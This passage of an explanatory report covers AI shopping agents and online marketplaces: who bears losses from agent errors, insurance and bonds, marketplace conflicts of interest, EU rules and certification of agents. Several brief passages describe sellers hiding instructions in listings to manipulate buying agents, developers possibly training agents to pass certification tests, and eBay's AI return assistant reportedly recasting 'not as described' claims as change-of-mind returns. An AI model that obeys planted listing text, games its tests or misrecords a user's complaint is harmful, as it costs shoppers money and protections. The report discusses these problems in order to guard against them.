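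Visa requires agent platforms to keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days, but a confirmation doesn't record the page that led to the purchase. A signed mandate can show that the shopper limited the agent to 35mm cameras, though few orders had one in 2026. The marketplace is in the best position to record what the listing said. It can save every version, including text that people can't see, and give both sides a copy in a dispute.

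Approval at checkout would change all three results. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on November 13, 2026, requires the user to approve each payment, for example with Face ID. Someone who has approved a $900 camera can hardly call the payment unauthorized, even if the approval screen didn't mention film size. So approval protects shoppers from some mistakes and makes them responsible for others. An approval screen should show the feature most likely to be wrong, as well as the item and the price.

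The shop may lose money even where the law favors it. The card issuer may reverse the payment if the shop can't show what the shopper authorized. Kahn reported that Ben Leventhal of the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs expects merchants to bear the risk of agent fraud, as they already do for most online card payments. At the same panel, the technology adviser Matt Maher said that if an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would still complain to the Gap and expect a refund.

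### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

When no rule clearly assigns a loss, it can go to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, an idea the law scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Who that is depends on which of the three causes led to the loss. If the request was vague, the shopper could have added "35mm" in a second, although the agent could also have asked. If the model misread a listing, only the developer can do much about it. If hidden text manipulated the agent, the shop could have left the text out at no cost, and the marketplace could have screened for it.

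The developer should be first in line to pay for model errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one order in 100 is wrong, and each wrong order costs $200 in postage and lost resale value, for an average loss of $2 an order. A second automatic check would cost the developer 10 cents an order and catch half the errors, saving $1. Reviewing each order would take $1 worth of the shopper's time and catch 80% of the errors, saving $1.60. Either is worthwhile alone, but the automatic check saves ten times what it costs. Once it is in place, the shopper's review would save only another 80 cents, which is less than the $1 it costs.

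Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judges sometimes express this as

B < PL,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the reduction in the chance of a loss that it brings, and L the size of the loss. Here B is 10 cents and PL is 0.005 × $200, or $1, so a developer that skipped the check would be negligent. If it runs the check, the shoppers bear the remaining loss. The rule is fair to careful developers, but it is nearly useless for a single $900 purchase. The shopper would need an expert to examine a model that the developer may have replaced since, and that would cost far more than the camera.

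Under strict liability, the developer pays for every order that departs from the shopper's instructions, even if the developer was careful. It would still run the check, which saves it 90 cents an order, and would probably add the remaining $1 to its price. The shopper has to prove only the instruction and the order, which a marketplace or bank can compare in minutes. The main drawback is that shoppers with guaranteed refunds may give careless instructions or disguise a change of mind as an agent's error. The rule should therefore cover only conditions that the shopper stated and the agent recorded before it bought.

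### Who can actually pay

Neither rule helps if the developer cannot pay what it owes. Suppose a faulty update causes 1,000 wrong purchases of $900 each, and the sellers refuse to take the goods back. A developer with $50,000 can pay less than 6% of the $900,000 it owes. It also has too little reason to be careful, like the ticket brokers who paid only a fraction of their penalties.

Compulsory insurance compensates shoppers and, if insurers charge more for error-prone agents, gives developers a reason to improve them. Marketplaces can require it without waiting for a law. Amazon already requires sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month to carry at least $1 million in liability insurance, though that insurance is meant for injuries and property damage.

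Insurers may be reluctant to cover losses caused by agents. They can predict car accidents because thousands of drivers make separate mistakes, but one bad update can make every copy of an agent fail on the same day. They also have few past claims to base prices on. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a developer can't assume its ordinary business policy covers these losses. Until the market develops, insurers could limit the total they pay for one faulty update, and the agent's maker or a shared industry fund could cover some of the rest.

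Bonds work better against fraud by sellers. A bond is money that a seller deposits with the marketplace and forfeits for proven cheating. Suppose the camera shop makes an extra $300 from each manipulated sale and completes 20 before anyone complains, for a total of $6,000. If the marketplace catches 80% of such sellers, the bond must be at least $6,000/0.8, or $7,500, to make cheating unprofitable.

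A person selling one old camera can't deposit $7,500. For small sellers, the marketplace can instead hold the payment until the buyer has had time to inspect the delivered item. A 30-day hold on $900 costs the seller about $7 at an interest rate of 10% a year, although it may cost much more for someone who needs the money for rent. Shorter holds for sellers with good records would reduce that burden. Bonds and holds do little to reduce honest errors by agents, because the seller can't prevent them.

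A marketplace could combine these tools. The shopper would bear the cost of vague instructions, but a right to return the item would reduce it. The developer would refund purchases that broke a recorded condition and would carry insurance to cover those refunds. The seller would pay for manipulation, out of a bond or a held payment. The marketplace would pay when it couldn't produce the listing, or when it had let in a seller whom nobody could find. No marketplace has published results from such a scheme, so the case for it rests on the incentives it would create.

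### Would strict liability shut out small developers?

A month of losses that a large company can absorb could put a three-person startup out of business. Small developers also often build on another company's AI model. They would have to pay for mistakes in a model they can't inspect, and the supplier's terms may prevent them from recovering the money. If only the largest companies can afford the risk, shoppers may have fewer agents to choose from, including fewer that are independent of the marketplaces, and may pay more for them.

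This objection partly overstates the problem, because refunds rise and fall with the number of orders. With the figures above, a developer that handles 5,000 orders a year would owe about $5,000, the same $1 an order as a company with 5 million. A sudden run of errors does threaten the startup, but insurance can turn that risk into a regular payment. Lawmakers could also cap the developer's liability at the price of each purchase, so that a wrong $900 camera never leads to a $50,000 claim for a missed photography job.

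Exempting small developers would be worse, because their customers would then bear the losses and a large company could put its riskiest agents in a small subsidiary to get the exemption. Careful startups would also have no way to show that they are safer than careless ones, whereas a refund guarantee gives shoppers a reason to try an unfamiliar agent.

Insurance may still favor established companies. An insurer with no data on a new agent will charge more or refuse to cover it, so a marketplace that requires coverage lets insurers decide who may enter. Lower purchase limits for newcomers would help. A new agent could start with a small deposit and purchases under $100, then get permission for larger purchases as it builds a record. At 50 orders a week, it could make at most $5,000 of wrong purchases, which a startup could plausibly cover itself.

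## Where marketplaces' own governance falls short

Ranking rules, deposits, held payments and access lists work only if a marketplace chooses to use them and can afford to. It often has good reason to use them, but not against every kind of harm.

### Why marketplaces should usually act first

A marketplace sees the search, messages, payment and return for the same item, while a regulator may see only a complaint months later. If an agent sends the same low offer to 500 sellers, the marketplace can pause it within minutes, but courts take much longer. Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after Muse launched, but spent nine months suing Perplexity before losing its injunction. A marketplace can also drop a bad rule the next day.

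A marketplace has a commercial reason to protect buyers, because a buyer who receives an empty box may never come back. This pressure is weaker when buyers don't notice the harm. The employees in Anthropic's Project Deal hardly noticed that weaker agents got them worse prices. Shoppers are also unlikely to notice if every phone cable costs $5.50 instead of $4. Sellers may notice more, but they can't easily leave a site that has most of their customers.

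### When higher prices pay the marketplace

The two cable shops from the pricing example show how fees affect a marketplace's interest in low prices. Suppose the marketplace charges either 10% of each sale or a flat 40 cents per cable. The table assumes the fee doesn't change the shops' prices.

| Outcome | Price | Cables sold per day | Income from 10% commission | Income from 40-cent fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
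| Both shops shown, competing | $4.00 | 12 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Both shops shown, colluding | $5.50 | 9 | $4.95 | $3.60 |
| Only the cheaper shop shown, competing | $1.00 | 13.5 | $1.35 | $5.40 |

With a percentage commission, the marketplace earns 15 cents a day more when the shops collude, while buyers lose $15.75 a day in consumer surplus. A ranking rule that pushed the price down to cost would reduce the marketplace's income by 72%. With a flat fee, the marketplace would earn more at lower prices because the shops would sell more cables. Losing shoppers to cheaper sites also gives a marketplace a reason to keep prices down, but a weak one if its rivals are equally expensive.

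Advertising creates a sharper conflict. Outside agents threaten Amazon's advertising income because they could skip the ads. Advertising provides nearly 10% of Amazon's revenue (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*) and brought in $78 billion over the latest 12 reported months (Radar Digital, 2026, *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent*).

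Amazon and Meta were negotiating an end to the block on Muse in November. Herrera's sources say the main issues are search results and advertising, and that Amazon also worries about the quality of Muse's results and about losing its direct relationship with customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers buy through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". In November he said Amazon might admit such agents in return for a "fair exchange of value". Amazon pays to run the store, so it can reasonably ask for payment. But if the payment takes the form of sponsored products in Muse's results, Muse could lose some of the independence that makes an outside agent useful to shoppers.

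Sellers also have to trust the marketplace to run its advertising auctions honestly. On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it had secretly inflated prices in its search-ad auctions (FTC, 2026). They put the overcharge at more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Amazon called the claims "misguided" and "patently false" and said the FTC misunderstood how advertisers operate (Knapp, 2026). No court has decided who is right. An advertiser who sees only its own bill would struggle to detect an overcharge like the one alleged.

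### Buy for Me and Walmart's gateway

A marketplace with its own shopping agent competes with the outside agents whose access it controls. More than 400 million customers used Amazon's agent, Alexa for Shopping, within a year, according to Jassy's figures (凤凰网, *AI购物冲击686亿美元广告生意，曝亚马逊与Meta展开谈判*, 2026). The agent can also find goods from other stores through a program called Shop Direct (林, *Walmart開放Muse代購，AI怎麼改變平台的競爭方式？*, 2026) and order some of them through Buy for Me.

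In January 2026, small merchants complained that Amazon's Buy for Me used their data without consent. Some also said that it listed goods that were out of stock or that they had never sold. Amazon replied that the program brings small businesses new customers and that any merchant can opt out by email.

Amazon therefore lets its own agent shop at a small store unless the store objects, but bars outside agents from shopping at Amazon unless it agrees. Sending paying customers to merchants doesn't justify this difference, because Muse would do that as well as Buy for Me. A merchant may also have good reasons to stay off Amazon, such as too little stock for a sudden rush, and has to deal with the customer when a listing is wrong. In fairness, a marketplace that requires outside agents to get permission should also get a store's permission before sending its own agent there.

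Walmart has chosen to cooperate instead. Since November 24, 2026, Muse users have been able to buy from Walmart in the Muse app, but through the gateway where Walmart picks the products. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, objects that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks the products. A shopper might use Muse for an independent opinion but get only the best item on a list that Walmart chose.

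Walmart's main defense is privacy. According to 林, Walmart can identify a customer's usual milk without giving Muse the customer's purchase history. *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart* (Сизов, 2026) reports that customers can also set spending limits and require approval before a purchase. These benefits are real, but none requires a secret ranking. Walmart could keep the purchase history private and still publish the main factors in its ranking, label paid placements, and let the agent request the full list sorted by price.

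Replacing a marketplace's ranking with an agent's doesn't make the ranking neutral either. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file of instructions said to come from Muse, Meta's agent. The instructions require Muse to choose its top five products from well-known merchants, drop products priced far below the normal range and, by default, check no more than three stores on the open web. Profound, which supplied the file, sells software that tracks how agents treat brands, and it cautions that the file may have changed since September.

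Profound also ran 50 shopping requests through one Muse account. Meta's own catalog typically supplied about 60 products, of which two reached the shopper. The web search supplied about four, and usually all of them reached the shopper. Shoppers can buy only products from Meta's catalog within the chat, and 凤凰网 reports that Meta plans to take a small fee from transactions, so Meta may soon have the same conflict of interest as the marketplaces.

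### California's case over prices on other sites

A marketplace can also affect prices on sites it doesn't own. Suppose a seller wants to keep $20 from each humidifier after fees. On a marketplace that takes a 15% commission, the seller has to charge $23.53. On the seller's own site, where card fees take 3%, $20.62 is enough. If the marketplace hides sellers who charge less elsewhere, the seller may raise the price on its own site to $23.53. The marketplace then appears to offer the lowest price, but some buyers pay almost $3 more than they otherwise would.

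California accused Amazon of this kind of pressure in 2022. In April 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had also found evidence that Amazon got brands, including Levi Strauss and Hanes, to push Walmart, Target and other rival stores to raise their prices (Godoy, 2026, *Judge likely to deny California's bid to stop Amazon's alleged price fixing*). Amazon has said that California has the case backwards, because sellers set their own prices and a store need not highlight uncompetitive offers. This reply addresses the claim about hidden sellers better than the claim that Amazon used brands to raise prices at Walmart and Target.

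Judge Ethan Schulman refused Bonta's request for an immediate order against the alleged price-fixing. The judge criticized the "last-minute request" and found that the state hadn't shown that the conduct was continuing (Law360, *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*) or that the order was needed to prevent impending injury (MLex, *Calif. AG fails to justify preliminary injunction against Amazon, state judge says*). The ruling doesn't decide whether Amazon broke the law.

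A separate FTC lawsuit from 2023 alleges that Amazon used a pricing program, Project Nessie, to raise prices where it predicted that other stores would follow. The agency says the program brought in more than $1 billion. Amazon says that the FTC misdescribes the program, that it was meant to keep price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that the company stopped using it years ago. If the FTC is right, Amazon profited from a method similar to the coordinated pricing that it is best placed to detect on its marketplace.

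Neither case will be over soon. The California trial was scheduled for January 2027, but the judge has called that date unrealistic. Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether the FTC trial should still start in late March, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

### Fraud and pricing across several sites

An honest marketplace can miss a fraud that is spread across several marketplaces, because it sees only its own orders. Suppose 2% of orders from honest sellers lead to a complaint. A fraudulent seller takes 50 orders on each of six marketplaces and gets three complaints on each. An honest seller with 50 orders would get three or more complaints about one time in 13, so no single marketplace has much evidence. If the marketplaces combined their records, they would see 18 complaints from 300 orders. An honest seller would get that many less than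 one time in 10,000.

Pricing programs can also affect each other across sites. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, which raised them roughly tenfold every ten rounds. One copy reached $23.7 million. Amazon could have stopped this with a limit on price increases. If the booksellers had been on different marketplaces, each operator would have seen only a seller following an outside price.

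*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, helps clarify who can act in such cases by distinguishing three settings according to how much governance the agents share. One organization may run every agent, several may bring agents into a place with common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A marketplace is the second kind, but Muse enters the third when it compares a camera on eBay with one on Etsy, because neither site's rules cover the whole search.

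The table applies that approach to four problems. The deployer is the organization that puts an agent to work, such as Meta or a shop with a pricing agent.

| Problem | Deployer | Marketplace | Needs cooperation between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads listings | Test the agent and correct it | Keep a copy of each listing | Compare error rates for the same agent |
| Seller hides instructions in a listing | Limit what the agent can spend | Screen listings and suspend the seller | Warn other sites about the seller |
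| Agent floods sellers with offers | Cap the agent's messages | Limit each principal | Report the agent to its operator |
| Pricing agents coordinate | Forbid price agreements and keep the messages | Watch prices and messages on its own site | Compare prices across sites |

The first column assumes a deployer who wants to follow the rules, and the framework leaves out deliberate violations, so it is more useful for accidents than for fraud. It also doesn't directly analyze deals between two consumers' agents, which are common on sites for used goods.

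### Suspensions, appeals and eBay's return assistant

Strict enforcement protects buyers, but it can ruin an honest seller. Suppose a shop earns $25,000 a year in profit on a marketplace. If the marketplace closes the shop by mistake, it loses only $3,000 in commission, because most of the shop's customers buy from other sellers on the site. If the chance of a mistake is 2%, a human review beforehand would prevent an average loss of $500 for the shop but only $60 for the marketplace. A $100 review is therefore worth doing overall, but the marketplace saves money by skipping it.

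Agents make marketplaces more likely to suspend honest users by mistake. A shop whose agent answers 300 messages overnight may look like a spammer, and a shopper whose agent logs in from a data center may look like a thief. The marketplace can pause only the risky activity, such as messages or payouts, while a person checks the account. This gives nearly the same protection as a suspension and lets the shop keep selling.

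Buyers can also lose out when software handles their complaints. eBay is introducing an AI assistant that replaces its return form with a conversation. Under eBay's Money Back Guarantee, buyers can return an item that doesn't match its listing even if the seller doesn't accept returns, but buyers who simply change their minds depend on the seller's policy. In *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, Morton (2026) reports complaints that the assistant moves buyers whose items don't match the listing into change-of-mind returns.

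One buyer ordered a men's jacket and received a women's jacket of a different model. The buyer selected "not as described", but the assistant offered no reason that fit, so the buyer chose the closest one, which was about size. The seller refused the return, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favor. Buyers could also skip the photos by continuing "under seller's policy", but when one user did this, the return form gave "No longer needed" as the reason.

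These reports come from a handful of users on eBay's forum, some of whom tested the assistant without submitting a return. They don't show how often the assistant changes the type of claim, or that eBay intended it to. eBay has a fair reason to ask for photos, since some buyers invent damage. But the assistant shouldn't change the type of claim without telling the buyer which protection they would lose. Some buyers still saw the old form in November, so eBay could compare the two groups and publish how many "not as described" claims were changed to changes of mind under each form.

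The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users more protection than eBay's forum does. A platform that removes a listing or suspends an account for breaking its rules must give reasons. Users then have six months to appeal for free, and the platform can't leave the appeal entirely to software. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions aren't binding.

In the first half of 2025, outside review bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People are more likely to appeal bad decisions, so this doesn't mean that half of all decisions are wrong. The figures cover social media rather than marketplaces, but they suggest that outside review finds many errors that a platform's own process misses.

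### What small marketplaces can afford

Amazon said that in 2023 it spent more than $1.2 billion and employed over 15,000 people to fight counterfeits, fraud and other abuse. A small marketplace needs many of the same checks but has far fewer sales to pay for them. Suppose a site for used cameras has $20 million in annual sales and keeps 10%, or $2 million, as income. A team that checks sellers and agents for $600,000 a year would cost 30% of that income. A site with 100 times the sales might need a team ten times as large, which would cost only 3% of its income.

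Fraudsters have good reason to look for the site with the weakest checks, so better enforcement on Amazon may send some of them to small marketplaces. These sites can buy bot protection and fraud detection from other companies, but they must then rely on decisions they can't examine. They also have little power over large AI companies. Amazon can negotiate with Meta over how Muse shows its products, while a small camera site may have no way to get Muse to visit.

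The EU exempts most companies with fewer than 50 employees and up to €10 million in turnover from its requirements to handle appeals and check traders. The exemption keeps small sites in business but leaves their users with the least protection. Free shared services would be better than forcing every site to build its own. For example, a government could let marketplaces check a seller's business registration automatically, and a trade association could pay for reviewers who handle appeals for many sites.

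### What outside oversight can add

Some outside remedies already have legal force, while others are still proposals.

| Remedy | Status in late 2026 | Problem it addresses best |
|---|---|---|
| DSA audits and data access | In force for the largest platforms | Conflicts of interest |
| EU Digital Markets Act | In force for designated "gatekeepers" | Conflicts of interest |
| DSA appeals | In force, with most small companies exempt | Unfair treatment of users |
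| Shared fraud reporting | Voluntary and partial | Fraud across sites, small budgets |
| Independent certification of agents | Mostly a proposal | Small budgets |
| Separate markets for agents | A proposal | Failures that spread between sites |

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon, Temu and AliExpress. These platforms must assess the risks they create and pay for an independent audit every year. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study those risks. A researcher could use the data to test whether a marketplace's own agent favors more profitable products. In November 2025, the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as one of these platforms.

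So far the DSA has mainly affected how marketplaces deal with illegal goods. In June 2025 the Commission made a set of promises by AliExpress legally binding, including better detection of illegal products and clearer information about traders. A month later, it preliminarily found that Temu hadn't properly assessed the risk of such products on its site. The DSA's yearly audits have a built-in weakness because the platform chooses and pays the auditor. They can also miss an agent whose behavior changes with every new model.

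The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with conflicts of interest more directly. Amazon's marketplace has had to comply since March 2024. Amazon can't rank its own products above similar ones from other sellers, use sellers' private data to compete with them, or stop them from charging less elsewhere. The ban on favoritism covers every way of presenting results, even when the shopper sees only one result, so it should apply to a recommendation by Amazon's own agent. Another rule lets users share their data with outside services in real time. A European shopper could authorize an agent to read their Amazon purchase history, the kind of data that Walmart withholds from Muse in the United States.

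The DMA doesn't clearly give outside agents a right to shop on Amazon, though, and its effect on marketplaces is hard to measure. The first fines, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, and neither concerned a shopping marketplace. Amazon had already settled an earlier EU case in 2022 by promising to treat sellers equally when choosing its featured offer, so it is hard to say which improvements came from the DMA.

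Neither law would link the 18 complaints from six marketplaces. Payment companies have a system that could serve as a model. When a bank stops serving a shop because of fraud, it can add the shop to Mastercard's MATCH list, where other banks can see the entry for five years. Marketplaces could share proven fraudsters' bank details and identity numbers in coded form. But one wrong suspension could then shut a seller out of every participating marketplace, so each entry should require evidence, notice to the seller, a chance to appeal and an end date. The marketplaces shouldn't share planned prices, since that could help sellers collude.

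Independent certification would save small marketplaces from testing every agent themselves. A laboratory could check whether an agent follows hidden instructions, favors the first listing or exceeds its budget, then publish the results. Visa and Mastercard already vet agents, but their approval to make payments doesn't show that an agent shops well. The laboratory would have to repeat its tests whenever the model changed, since an update can reverse an agent's bias. It should also keep some tests secret, or developers could train agents to pass them. If AI companies paid the laboratory, it would have the same conflict of interest as the DSA's auditors, so a fee on all certified agents would be safer than a contract with each company.

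Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose a more ambitious change. They call markets where agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy" and ask how permeable it is, meaning how easily trouble there can spread to the rest of the economy. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices. They suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, along with auctions and verifiable credentials.

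In one example, two agents are trying to book the same holiday accommodation. The agent that gives way is paid by the other in the agents' currency, which it can spend on something its own user cares about more. For concert tickets, such a system could let fans show how much they want a seat without spending more money. But this works only if each fan starts with the same amount of the currency and can't buy more, and a reseller with 100 accounts would start with 100 times as much. The system would therefore need the same proof of identity as a lottery.

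Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single company controls permeability, so one marketplace can't create these barriers alone. Their proposal also doesn't remove conflicts of interest, because whoever runs the currency or the auction could favor its own agents. A marketplace could still try a small version. In addition to the purchase limits for new agents, it could require them to use a prepaid balance and let them trade only a limited set of products. It could then publish what went wrong before letting them spend more.
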